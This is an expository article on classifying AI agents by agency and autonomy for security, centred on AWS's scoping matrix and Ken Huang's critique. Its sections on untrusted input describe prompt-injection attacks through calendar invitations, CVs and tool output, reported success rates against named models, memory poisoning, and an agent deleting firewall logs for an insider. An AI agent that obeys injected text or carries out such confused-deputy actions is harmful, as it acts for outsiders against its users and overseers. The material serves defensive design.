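# Classifying AI agents by degree of agency for security

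## What is being classified, and why

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), pursues a goal by calling other programs and reacting to what they return. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, process documents and arrange meetings. One agent may only look up opening hours while another moves money, so security teams sort agents into levels and apply stricter controls to the higher levels. Several organisations and researchers have published classification schemes since 2025, but they disagree about what the levels should measure.

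Definitions of an agent also differ. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents by their result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by what controls the steps, requiring that LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses a more mechanical test, counting a system as an agent if it runs a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. This excludes programs that pass text through a fixed series of steps, though some security frameworks classify those too.

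### The agent loop

By itself, the model only produces text. The software around it, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, lets it call tools, which are functions that fetch data or do something outside the model. The harness gives the model the user's request and a description of each available tool, detects output that names a tool, runs that tool, and adds the result to the text that the model processes next.

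*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a framework that Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, published in November 2025, uses a calendar assistant as its example. Suppose a user wants to meet with a colleague, Priya, for half an hour before the end of the week.

| Step | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user types the request, and the harness passes it to the model. | Start |
| 2 | The model picks the calendar-search tool and fills in two names and a range of dates. | Decides |
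| 3 | The harness runs the search, and the calendar server returns both people's entries. | Reads |
| 4 | No slot is free, so the model picks out a vaguely titled entry in Priya's calendar and requests its details. | Decides |
| 5 | The server returns the description, which shows that the entry is a leftover from a cancelled event. | Reads |
| 6 | The model settles on that slot and writes a call to the booking tool. | Decides |
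| 7 | The harness runs the call. A new entry appears in both calendars and an invitation goes out. | Changes |
| 8 | The server returns a confirmation, the model reports to the user, and the loop ends. | Reads |

Here, "decides" just means that the model's output determines what the software does next. Only step 7 changes anything outside the agent, but by then the model has already chosen whose calendar to search, which entry to open and how to interpret it. Without the booking tool, the assistant would be a read-only system that still searches, opens entries and proposes a time, but leaves the user to make the booking.

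### Agency and autonomy

Such an assistant's agency and autonomy can vary separately. Agency is the range of actions a system is permitted and able to take. Autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a human stepping in. Letting the assistant cancel meetings as well as book them raises its agency. Removing a prompt that asks the user to approve the booking between steps 6 and 7 raises its autonomy. AWS separates the two because agency calls for boundaries and permissions, while autonomy calls for oversight and monitoring of behaviour.

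Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe a case at each extreme, both from public administration. In the one they call the Supertool, an official triggers every step by hand, and the agent then updates a database record or sends out a formal notice. Its actions are powerful and often irreversible, but it takes none of them unprompted, so agency is high and autonomy low. Their Autonomous Monitor continuously scans new legislation, writes briefings and posts them to an internal dashboard, while a supervisor reads the output and looks out for exceptions. Nobody approves its individual steps, yet it has only read access to its sources. (Posting to a dashboard is a change of a sort. Safin and Balta treat the monitor as read-only because it cannot alter any system of record, so even a textbook case depends on which changes one chooses to count.)

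Agency and autonomy can vary separately, but not every combination is sensible. As autonomy rises, a person has fewer chances to catch an error, and Safin and Balta conclude that agency should shrink to what the model can handle reliably alone. Their argument is qualitative and rests on no measured relationship, but it is hard to see how its direction could be wrong.

Writers use these terms differently. Reid and colleagues use "agency" for the capacity to act purposefully towards goals, and "action space" for what an agent can reach. The security writer Ken Huang, in a reply to AWS, uses "agency level" for what this text calls autonomy. Safin and Balta define agency as what a system can perceive and affect, so access to new data can raise a system's agency even if it can't change anything new. This difference affects which systems count as having agency, because on their definition a system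 that can only read already has some.

### Permissions and least privilege

What an agent can do is different from what it is allowed to do. A model that could competently negotiate a contract may have no access to the contracts system, while a much weaker one may have administrator rights. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an assessment of what an agent can do informs, but does not determine, how much autonomy an organisation allows it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes permission to take part in an action from the independence with which that action may proceed. An agent might have permission to prepare a payment but still need a person's approval before the money moves.

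Permissions work best when they are enforced outside the model. When the calendar assistant tries to open one of Priya's entries, the server checks whether the assistant's account has that right and refuses if it does not, whatever text the model has produced. In a separate post, AWS calls a complete set of such checks a "security box" and points out that manipulating the model cannot bypass it. However, the box does not prevent misuse that the permissions allow.

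Under the rule of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its American, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts apply this rule throughout their 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. One of their examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's. In another scenario, an organisation gives a software-update agent broad write access to company devices. An insider without special rights asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that does something for a person who could not have done it directly.

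If the system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can later exploit an outdated approval.

### Untrusted input and prompt injection

The insider in that scenario had to type a request, but someone with no access to the agent may achieve the same result through step 5 of the calendar example, where an event's description enters the text that the model processes. Anyone who knows Priya's address can send her an invitation containing any text they like. Such content is untrusted input. If it contains an instruction, such as to cancel all of Friday's meetings, and the model follows it, the result is a prompt injection. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) shows that this works in practice against Google's Gemini assistants, through emails, calendar events and shared documents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting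 data* (2026), the company Miggo Security later found another calendar weakness, which has since been fixed.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The fix is to send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine never treats the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix does not work for LLMs. An LLM receives a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text), with no separate place for data, and predicts the next token. When a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, the instruction and the CV are in the same sequence. If a line hidden in the CV tells the model to approve the candidate, the model can follow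 it just as it follows the recruiter's instruction.

Developers label text to show whether it came from the user or a tool, and they train models to give those labels weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, on identical passages under different labels. The probes showed that models represent text worded like a user's request as the user's, even when its label marks it as a tool's output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. If the fault lies in how models represent the source of a text, blocking suspicious phrases will not fix it, because an attacker can always find another phrasing.

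Attacks have nonetheless become much harder. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 attempts in one general test succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, they never succeeded when two additional layers of software were running, one to scan incoming content and one to block dangerous actions. Without those layers, the success rate was 3.7%. However, a real attacker need not stop at 15 attempts or keep to the tested scenarios. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security organisation OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

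David C therefore advises designers to assume that an injection may succeed and to ask what the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule that when a model processes content from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly to the calendar assistant, this rule would forbid the booking in step 7 because the model had read a stranger's text in step 5. A less restrictive fix is to apply least privilege by giving the assistant a search tool that returns only free and busy times. This keeps outsiders' text from the model, but the assistant then cannot discover that an entry is a leftover.

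### What a level is for

The most obvious use of a classification is to choose controls. AWS warns on its public-sector blog that treating all AI systems alike will over-constrain low-risk systems or under-govern highly autonomous ones, so its matrix lists different measures for each level. For example, an agent that needs human approval must keep an audit trail of those approvals, while one that starts its own work needs continuous monitoring of its behaviour.

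A level can also determine who must authorise a deployment. In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, Huang (2025) gives an agent 1 point if it can only read, 2 if it can only write and 3 if it can do both, then multiplies the points by 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high autonomy. An agent that reads and writes with medium autonomy scores 3 × 2 = 6, which requires approval from the organisation's leadership. Reid and colleagues rank systems by how much governance the interacting agents share, and use the ranking to help an organisation decide whether to deploy a system at all.

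The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an organisation keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent missing from it. Readers would learn little about risk from a list of names alone because, as Lassiter and Bent observe, people use the word "agent" for a system that calls a tool, one that pursues a long objective independently, and one that adapts over time. Recording a level of agency beside each name lets the organisation compare agents, at least if two assessors would give the same system the same level.

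These uses require different information. An executive approving a deployment wants a single number, but the engineer configuring access needs to know which data and tools are involved, which a single number can easily leave out. A level's usefulness therefore depends largely on what it measures, and the frameworks differ on this.

AWS classifies agents mainly by their power to change things, so a calendar assistant without a booking tool falls into its lowest level, "no agency". Huang objects that decisions made while reading count too, since even that assistant chooses which sources to consult and what to report. A third approach is to measure independence from humans. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, which runs from a user who directs every action to a user who can only watch. The last approach is to classify agents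 by their combination of tools. Opening strangers' invitations and sending email may each look harmless, but if an agent can do both, an outsider could use an invitation to make it email out private data.

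## Agency as permission to change things

AWS had a security matrix for applications built on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including LLMs). Such an application takes a prompt, returns an answer and stops, so a successful attack affects one request and its response. Agents can also keep memory between sessions, call other systems and start work without being asked. Aaron Brown and Matt Saner, two AWS security specialists, later wrote the agentic matrix to cover these abilities. It sorts agents into four scopes, called no agency, prescribed agency, supervised agency and full agency.

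The matrix defines agency by what a system is permitted and able to do, and autonomy by how independently it acts. But AWS also counts how tightly a human bounds the agent as part of agency. Its example of an agent with no agency follows a workflow that people designed, while an agent with full agency works out how to reach a goal, which has more to do with independence than with permissions. The overlap matters most in Scope 1, where AWS requires both narrow permissions and a designed workflow.

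### The four scopes

AWS illustrates every scope with the same calendar assistant.

| Scope | Who starts the work | What the assistant does | Who decides on the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | The user | Searches both calendars and suggests times | The user, who then makes the booking by hand |
| 2. Prescribed agency | The user | Suggests a time and offers to send the invitation | The user, whose approval lets the assistant send it |
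| 3. Supervised agency | The user | Picks the best slot and books it | The assistant |
| 4. Full agency | The assistant, after reading a meeting summary in which six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday | Finds a time for all six and books it | The assistant |

In Scope 1, the software follows predefined steps. A model may produce unpredictable text within a step, but it does not choose the next step, and the agent is "essentially, read-only". The calendar assistant searches via a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, but it cannot book anything.

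A Scope 2 agent can query data and run analyses by itself and ask the user for missing context, but it needs explicit human approval for "all actions of consequence". AWS adds that such an agent cannot access sensitive resources without authorisation, so some reading needs approval too, although AWS's later test for this scope mentions only changes.

In Scope 3, a person sets the objective and starts the agent, which then plans, selects tools and makes changes without further approval. It may ask for guidance on an unusual case, but it can carry on without an answer. A Scope 4 agent also starts its own work and runs continuously, while people give strategic direction. Even an agent with "full" agency must not operate beyond its designed purpose, according to AWS's overview page, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*.

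The assistant's tools barely change after Scope 2. In Scopes 2, 3 and 4, it can search calendars and create bookings. These scopes differ in who approves a booking and who starts the work. AWS nevertheless gives agency and autonomy the same rating in each scope: none, limited, high and full in Scopes 1 to 4. The scopes therefore have no place for an agent that is high on one and low on the other.

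### Where one scope ends and the next begins

Scope 1 and Scope 2 differ in whether the agent can make changes at all. When an assistant suggests a meeting, a Scope 1 user books it by hand, while a Scope 2 user clicks "yes" and the assistant books it. Both users make the same decision and get the same calendar entry. In Scope 1, only the user's own account can write to the calendar, so a fault in the assistant cannot produce a booking. In Scope 2, the assistant can write to it too, and only the approval step prevents it from booking a meeting the user doesn't want. The controls that AWS recommends for Scope 2 therefore focus on that step and include multi-factor authentication for approvers, cryptographically signed decisions and approval tokens that expire.

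Scope 2 becomes Scope 3 when the agent can make a change that no human has individually approved. The original phrase, "actions of consequence", left room for argument about whether, say, saving a draft is consequential. AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, a May 2026 post for public-sector and regulated organisations, identifies this boundary as the one where many organisations most need clarity. It sets a stricter criterion. If a system can modify any state "without a human explicitly approving that specific action", it belongs in Scope 3 or higher. The post also compares the two scopes by attribute:

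| Attribute | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Proposes each one and waits for approval | Makes them within defined boundaries |
| Tools | Uses a fixed set | Selects them according to context |
| Data | Reads operational data, and writes only after approval | Reads and writes within its permissions |
| Workflow | Single-step or linear | Multistep, with branches |
| Example | Drafts a plan to fix a fault and waits for an engineer | Detects a misconfiguration, applies a preapproved fix and notifies the team |

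Under the criterion, approval must cover "that specific action", so a standing instruction to book any free slot this week does not count as approval of a particular booking. The preapproved fix in the table belongs in Scope 3 because people approved the type of fix, not this use of it. If a system can make even one kind of write without specific approval, the whole system moves to a higher scope.

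An agent's attributes can match different scopes. For example, an agent might select its own tools and follow a branching plan but wait for approval before every write. Its tools and workflow would suggest Scope 3, but the criterion puts it in Scope 2. The criterion presumably takes precedence over the attributes, since AWS offers it as the way to decide.

Some of AWS's other advice makes it hard for a system to stay in Scope 2. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends human decisions for high-consequence operations, such as modifying valuable production data, moving money or sending sensitive information outside the organisation. It advises against approval steps for routine actions, because overloaded reviewers start to approve by reflex. It also recommends recording the agent's proposals, the human's decisions and the outcomes, and using that record to remove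 prior approval for one type of operation at a time. A calendar assistant might eventually book internal meetings unattended but still ask before inviting an outsider. Under the May criterion, the whole assistant enters Scope 3 with its first unattended booking, although most of its permissions and approval steps are unchanged.

Scope 4 begins where the agent starts work itself, though its permissions may be identical to those of a Scope 3 agent. This test is the hardest to apply because it is unclear what counts as starting. Under AWS's definition, a Scope 3 agent can start from "an upstream human-managed workflow" as well as from a direct request. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, part of its design guidance for agents, instead separates work that a human requested from work triggered by a schedule, an event, an alarm or another agent. An agent that runs a nightly report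 scheduled by an employee could therefore fall under Scope 3 or Scope 4.

The May post's own Scope 3 examples have this problem. They include an agent that detects a misconfiguration and others that respond automatically to defined security events. Events trigger these agents, so a strict reading of the test would put them in Scope 4. AWS may keep them in Scope 3 because people defined the events beforehand, but the original matrix lists "predefined conditions" among the triggers for Scope 4. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about such a system, though they are less likely to disagree about whether a system belongs in Scope 1 or Scope 2.

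### Two conditions in Scope 1

Only one of the seven characteristics AWS lists for a Scope 1 system is that the agent cannot directly change its environment. Most of the others describe a fixed workflow: the steps and branches are set in advance, the model does no planning, and each tool belongs to a specific step. Scope 1 therefore requires both read-only access and a fixed workflow, and a system can have either without the other.

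Without its booking tool, the assistant that looked for a time to meet Priya could not change anything, so it would meet the read-only condition. But it would fail the fixed-path condition, because it opened a vaguely titled entry, a step that no designer had specified. It would not fit Scope 2 either, because it would make no changes for anyone to approve.

A system that can change things but does no planning is just as easy to build. Suppose a program sends every incoming invoice to a model to be categorized, then records the category in the company's accounts. The program follows the same steps every time and the model only picks a category, but its output changes a record without anyone's approval. Under the May criterion, this program belongs in Scope 3 or higher, alongside agents that plan long tasks for themselves.

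The two conditions also protect against different failures. Read-only access limits what can change, whatever the model produces, while a fixed path limits what the model can influence. If a calendar entry contains a hidden instruction, a fixed workflow may produce a misleading summary, but the instruction cannot make the software open a different calendar. That protection disappears once the model chooses what to read next, even though the agent is still read-only.

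AWS's later guidance relies mainly on the read-only condition. The May 2026 post still mentions fixed execution paths in its definition of Scope 1, but its criterion concerns only changes of state. *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision*, another AWS public-sector post, shortens the definition to "The AI responds but takes no action." A research assistant that plans its own searches could fit this shorter definition but not the original one.

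### Controls across the scopes

The matrix assigns controls to each scope under six headings, which AWS calls security dimensions:

- Identity context concerns who or what is making a request, and with which rights.
- Data, memory and state protection keeps stored information from leaking and from tampering. One threat is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that influences the agent's later decisions.
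- Audit and logging records what the agent did and, in the higher scopes, the reasoning that led to it.
- Agent and foundation-model controls include filters on inputs and outputs, and isolation of the agent's software from other programs.
- Agency perimeters and policies limit the agent's actions and the computing resources it can use.
- Orchestration controls how the agent's steps, tools and any other agents work together.

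The requirements grow with the scope, and some of them take more human work. AWS argues that as scopes rise, the people overseeing an agent do less starting, reviewing and approving of individual actions and much more auditing and validation. An organisation that moves an agent from Scope 2 to Scope 3 to save its reviewers' time should therefore expect to spend some of that time on auditing and validation.

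Identity controls, for example, build up from one scope to the next. In Scope 1, the user and the connected services prove who they are, and the agent receives read-only permissions on the few systems its workflow needs. Scope 2 also checks the identity of the person who approves a change, because otherwise anyone who reached the approval screen could authorise it.

In Scope 3 the agent must authenticate as itself and act under authority delegated by the user. The AWS identity guidance describes a safe way to do this, in which each request carries the user's identity as signed data. The calendar server can then check the user's rights, and the agent never takes over the user's credentials. If the agent assumed the user's role instead, it would have all the user's permissions for the whole session, and the log would no longer show whether the user or the agent had acted.

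Scope 4 adds continuous verification of identity and attestation, which is evidence that an agent is the software it is supposed to be. It also raises the question of whose authority an agent should use, which the calendar example leaves open. AWS has the assistant book the whiteboard session with the identity of "the user who is asking for the meeting", but nobody asked for it. Six people agreed to meet, and another agent wrote that down. If the assistant uses the authority of the person with the widest access, it may do something for the other five that they could not have done themselves, which would be the confused-deputy problem again.

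The agency perimeters change in a less reassuring way, because the agents with the most freedom have the most flexible limits. Scope 1 has hard-coded limits and fixed quotas. In Scope 2, people can change the limits through an approval process and grant extra access for a set time. In Scope 3, software evaluates and adjusts the limits while the agent is running. Scope 4 has "self-adjusting boundaries" and "autonomous limit adaptation".

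AWS's later guidance corrects for this with fixed limits. In its principles post, which describes the "security box" of fixed checks outside the model, AWS argues that some limits will probably stay in place however well an agent performs, because the consequences of crossing them are unacceptable. The May 2026 post explains that in Identity and Access Management (IAM), AWS's permissions system, a permissions boundary sets a ceiling that no other policy can exceed. For higher-scope agents, AWS also recommends limits on the whole account. Adjustable limits are much easier to accept when a fixed ceiling caps them. However, AWS leaves open the possibility that specialised agents will one day replace some of the fixed controls.

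### How much protection Scope 1 needs

AWS originally recommended nine measures for Scope 1, more than for any other scope. It named prompt injection as one of the main challenges, because hidden instructions might break the predetermined flow. The measures include validating the input to every step, preventing changes to workflow definitions, watching for attempts to leave the workflow, and comparing the software's actual path with the expected one. The matrix also lists guardrails, which filter what enters and leaves the model.

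The post on the location of agents is much less strict. AWS says that an organisation's existing computing, permission and network controls "are sufficient" for Scope 1. The post introduces Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which filters content and detects prompt injection, only at Scope 3. In the AWS white paper *Securing Multi-Agent Agentic AI Systems With Design Principles and Prioritization Framework*, Medgyessy (2026) likewise rates the risk in Scope 1 as "minimal" because a compromised interaction affects only a specific request.

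The original post applied that reasoning to applications that take a prompt, answer it and stop. But a Scope 1 agent can search calendars and databases, so a single compromised request may expose anything the agent has permission to read.

Existing controls still determine which data the agent can reach, and they log its access. But permission and network controls do not examine the meaning of a text, so they cannot detect that a hidden instruction has distorted an answer. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. According to the article, prompt injection matters even at the simplest stage of deployment, before an agent has tools or autonomy. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend using the company's existing access system to limit each query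 to records the user may see, and filtering the results before they reach the model.

The claim that existing controls suffice is thus defensible for data access, provided the organisation applies them to each user's queries, but it is much weaker for the accuracy of the agent's reports. If outsiders can write any of the text a Scope 1 agent reads, the original list of nine measures is the better guide.

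### A similar line in a US government request

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. In January 2026 it asked developers, companies and researchers how to secure AI agents, and it drew a line close to AWS's. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems "capable of taking actions that affect external state", by which CAISI means persistent changes outside the agent system itself. Unless they bear directly on the security of such agents, it leaves out general questions about generative AI, as well as chatbots and retrieval systems "not orchestrated to act autonomously". (A retrieval system looks up documents and gives them to a model so that it can base its answer on them.)

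The criterion covers only changes that are both persistent and outside the agent system. A new calendar entry qualifies because it remains in a system that other people use. A note that the agent saves in its own memory is persistent but inside the agent system, so it does not qualify, even though a false note could distort many later decisions. AWS addresses this case with a separate control, recommending that Scope 1 and Scope 2 agents be able to read their memory but not modify it, so that an injected instruction cannot change what the agent relies on later.

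CAISI was choosing what to ask about, not rating risks, so leaving most chatbots out of its consultation on agents does not imply that they are safe. The wording also leaves a gap like the one in Scope 1. A retrieval agent that plans its own searches acts autonomously, so the exclusion does not clearly apply to it. But it makes no persistent external changes, so it does not meet the criterion for inclusion either.

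In May 2026 CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, in which Riggs, Hamin and colleagues report wide agreement among respondents that agents pose new security threats and that established cybersecurity practices need adapting to them. Because CAISI had asked about agents that can change things, this agreement is poor evidence about whether read-only agents need less protection.

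### The case for drawing the line at change

When a read-only assistant suggests a bad time for a meeting, a person can catch the mistake before anything is booked. An assistant that books meetings itself puts the same mistake straight into several calendars. As AWS points out, an agent can complete an unintended action before a human has time to intervene. Cancelling a meeting is easy, but an organisation may be unable to recover a payment or restore a deleted record. In its request, NIST asked to what extent methods for undoing agents' actions are used in practice.

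Power to change things is only a rough guide to reversibility, however. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats them separately. It considers the range of an agent's actions, including whether it can write as well as read, then whether those actions are reversible and how autonomous the agent is. Creating a calendar entry and deleting a customer database are both writes, but they hardly belong in the same risk category. A defender of the AWS line can reply that treating every write as serious is a sensible precaution until someone has examined the individual operations. This reply works for changes but does not cover disclosure, which can also be irreversible and need not alter any of the organisation's records.

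A stronger argument is that read-only access protects data from alteration whatever causes the agent to fail. If the agent's account has no right to delete a file, the deletion fails whether the model misunderstood the request, followed an injected instruction or pursued a goal its developers did not intend. With read-only access to the firewall logs, the software-update agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario could not have deleted them, however the insider worded the request. Read-only access does not fully protect the availability of systems. Agents can also disrupt other systems by overwhelming them with requests, as IMDA notes, and read requests can be enough to do this.

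Write permissions are also unusually easy to enforce. An IAM policy can specify which operations an agent may call, on which resources and under what conditions, such as the time of day or the network address of the request. Auditing is straightforward too, because AWS's standard logs record each call with the caller's identity, the time and the request details. An auditor can compare those entries with the permissions the agent was supposed to have.

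It is much harder to establish how independently an agent makes decisions. The auditor would need to know what prompt the agent received, which alternatives it considered and why it chose one of them. AWS warns that this requires separate logging of the model's inputs and reasoning. A model update doesn't give write permission to a role that lacks it, but it can make findings about independence out of date. The AWS principles post recommends testing agents again after model updates because they can alter the agents' behaviour.

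People can change the role. The AWS identity guidance describes teams that respond to "access denied" errors by widening an agent's permissions without checking whether the agent should have that access. Each change may seem minor, but a single new write permission can take an agent out of Scope 1. Organisations therefore need to recheck an agent's classification whenever its permissions change, and software can do much of this.

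The distinction is also simple enough to apply to many systems. An assessor can usually tell whether an agent can change anything from its list of tools and permissions, without running the agent or understanding the model. According to AWS, most organisations that take an inventory find Scope 1 and Scope 2 systems they had never formally classified, and a quick test helps them work through that backlog.

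This classification also gives organisations a natural starting point. Medgyessy proposes read-only agents for the first three months, agents that need approval for the next three, and Scope 3 agents for selected tasks in the second half of the year. Scope 4 agents are not introduced until the second year. The paper gives no evidence for these intervals, but the order makes sense because people can compare a read-only agent's recommendations with their own decisions before they let it act.

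The test is hardest to apply to computer-use agents, which operate a browser or a desktop. IMDA observes that such an agent does not depend on specifically defined tools and can do anything a person could do with the same computer and browser. Its list of tools may contain only "click" and "type", so an assessor cannot tell reading from writing by the list, because the same click tool can open a calendar entry or delete it. To make such an agent read-only, an organisation has to restrict the accounts it logs in with on every site where it might change something.

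## The objection that reading is already agency

An organisation can make a computer-use agent read-only by restricting its accounts, but the agent still decides which pages to open and what to tell the user. Ken Huang, who runs DistributedApps.ai, argues that decisions like these already amount to agency. On 16 December 2025 he replied to the matrix AWS had published on 21 November, writing on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. He finds the matrix's name for Scope 1, "no agency", misleading and proposes "Read-Only Limited Agency" instead.

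Huang accepts that write permissions matter. For example, he considers a fraud-detection agent that can flag transactions but not block them "inherently lower risk" than an agent that can make changes with a person's approval. He objects that the label obscures the risks that remain when an agent cannot write.

### Four decisions and four threats

According to Huang, a read-only agent makes four kinds of decision by itself. It forms queries and search strategies, chooses which data sources to consult, decides how to combine and present what it finds, and judges what is relevant and what to put first. Suppose an employee asks a read-only assistant why sales fell in the spring. The assistant might search the orders database, then customer complaints, then the personnel records, and report that sickness in the sales team was the main cause. It has changed no records, but nobody told it to look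 at the personnel records, and the employee sees only the explanation it ranked first.

Huang derives four threats from such decisions:

- Data exfiltration, which he describes as the unauthorised aggregation of sensitive information. This is broader than the usual meaning, since an aggregate can stay inside the company.
- Privacy violations, where the agent reads personal information beyond its intended purpose, as the assistant did with the personnel records.
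- Information disclosure, where an answer reveals something confidential that no single record states. The employee might work out from the report which colleague is seriously ill.
- Reconnaissance, where someone uses the agent to probe how the organisation's data is structured, in preparation for an attack.

These threats do not all depend on the agent's decisions. If permissions are too broad, a fixed report that a programmer wrote can expose personal data just as well as an agent can. Reconnaissance depends much more on the agent's decisions, because effective probing means choosing each query based on the last answer.

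### The argument from controls

Huang's main argument for the new name is that read-only agents need controls such as data classification, access logs, query limits, data-loss prevention (software that stops sensitive data from leaving) and access rules that depend on what a request means. He concludes that this need demonstrates that these systems "do exercise agency", though only in reading.

This conclusion assumes, though Huang does not say so, that only something with agency needs these controls. A hospital's patient database is a counterexample. It needs classification, access logs, query limits and protection against bulk copying, yet it does nothing until someone queries it. The hospital needs the controls because the data is sensitive and a curious employee, a thief with a stolen password or an AI agent might misuse it. The need for controls therefore shows that there is a risk,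 but does not by itself show agency.

AWS's later view that existing controls suffice for Scope 1 is also a problem for the argument. Organisations introduced those controls for ordinary software, so they are hardly a sign of agency. Huang's list also goes beyond AWS's original Scope 1 measures, which do not mention data-loss prevention or a limit on how many records an agent may collect.

A better argument compares two systems with the same data and permissions, one that follows a fixed workflow and one in which a model plans its own searches. If a control works on the first but not the second, the cause must be the model's freedom to decide, because nothing else differs. One of AWS's controls, the comparison of actual and expected paths, does fail on the second system, because a model that plans its own searches has no expected path. This argument succeeds, but only for systems that choose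 their own path, and AWS can answer that those were never in Scope 1.

### What a fixed path rules out

The fixed-path condition in AWS's original text gives this answer good support, and Huang's own summary of Scope 1 mentions "fixed workflow paths". Yet the agent he goes on to describe devises search strategies, which a fixed path would prevent. His four decisions fare differently under this condition:

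| Decision | Calendar example | Can a Scope 1 workflow leave it to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Forming queries and search strategies | Which names and dates to search for, and whether to search again | In part: the model can fill in a query at a set step, but cannot plan further searches |
| Choosing sources | Whose calendar to search and which entries to open | No, except at branches that a designer built in |
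| Combining and presenting results | Turning two calendars into a list of free times | Yes |
| Ranking by relevance | Putting Thursday morning above Friday evening | Yes |

The reply therefore answers about half of the objection. In AWS's example of Scope 1, the assistant analyses the best times to meet, so it judges which times are relevant. AWS calls the results "contextual recommendations" on its overview page. A user who sees three suggested times may never learn that the assistant left out a fourth.

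The reply also has a drawback. A self-directed reader (an agent that can only read but plans its own searches) may have the same permissions as a fixed workflow. If AWS excludes this agent from "no agency" because it plans, then agency must include some decision-making as well as permission to change things, which is most of what Huang wanted to establish.

### The self-directed reader has no clear scope

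If a self-directed reader does not belong in Scope 1, it does not fit well in Scope 2 either. Scope 2 allows agents to read and analyse data by themselves, but it also assumes that they can make changes with a person's approval. Its distinctive controls protect that approval step, so they do not help secure an agent that makes no changes.

AWS's May 2026 post places a system in Scope 2 if a person must review and confirm every write operation. An agent that only reads meets this condition trivially, because it has no write operations to review. On this reading, an agent that reads autonomously and one that needs approval to write end up in the same scope. Huang criticises AWS's single scale for this in a longer version of the article on his own site. He points out that the reading agent's main risks are mass data collection and persistent probing, while the writing agent's are corrupted data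 and unauthorised changes.

Other AWS criteria point to higher scopes. Huang's fraud-detection agent continuously monitors a company's payments, opens its own investigations and combines transaction histories with customer behaviour. Its permissions match Scope 1 and its autonomous reading matches Scope 2. But it plans like a Scope 3 agent and starts its own work, as a Scope 4 agent does.

AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in cloud applications, raised the same difficulty. In one example from AWS, the database behind a service that shortens web addresses has started throttling requests. The agent traces the dependencies between the service's components and finds that a code change went live 47 minutes before the trouble began. AWS advertises that "autonomous investigation starts immediately", but in its guidance on limiting the agent's access, it tells customers to grant read-only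 permissions.

The agent was close to read-only, but may never have been strictly so, since AWS's security documentation also refers to "limited-write" protections. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, reports that every update to the agent's permissions had extended what it could read, until an update on 25 August 2026 let it make changes. An assessor can now choose between Scopes 2 and 3 by asking whether a person approves each change. Before that update, asking this was not useful for an agent that was already conducting its own investigations.

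### Three meanings of agency

Part of the trouble is that "agency" has three meanings in this dispute. It can mean permission, which is the range of operations open to a system. It can mean decision-making, which is how much the model settles for itself. Or it can mean effect on the world, which is what the system changes, directly or through someone else. The same system can rank high on one and low on another:

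| System | Permission | Decisions left to the model | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow that suggests meeting times | Read two calendars | Ranking and wording | Through the user |
| Self-directed fault investigator | Read many systems | What to examine next and what to conclude | Through engineers or other agents |
| Program that files invoices by category | Change one field in the accounts | The category | Direct |
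| Calendar assistant in Scope 3 | Read calendars and create bookings | Which time to book | Direct |

The name "no agency" is accurate only if agency means a direct effect on the world. AWS formally defines agency by an agent's permissions, which cover the systems it can interact with, the operations it can perform, and the resources it can modify. Searching a calendar is an operation on a system, so by this definition even a fixed workflow that can only read has a little agency. This is a better reason for Huang's new name than his argument from controls, and AWS cannot answer it by pointing out that the workflow follows a fixed path. AWS could reasonably say that "no agency" is short for "no power to change anything", but then the label would use "agency" in a different sense from the definition.

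Huang mostly has decision-making in mind, although he also cites the agent's "data access privileges", which are permissions. He adds to the confusion by using "agency level" to mean autonomy in his alternative matrix.

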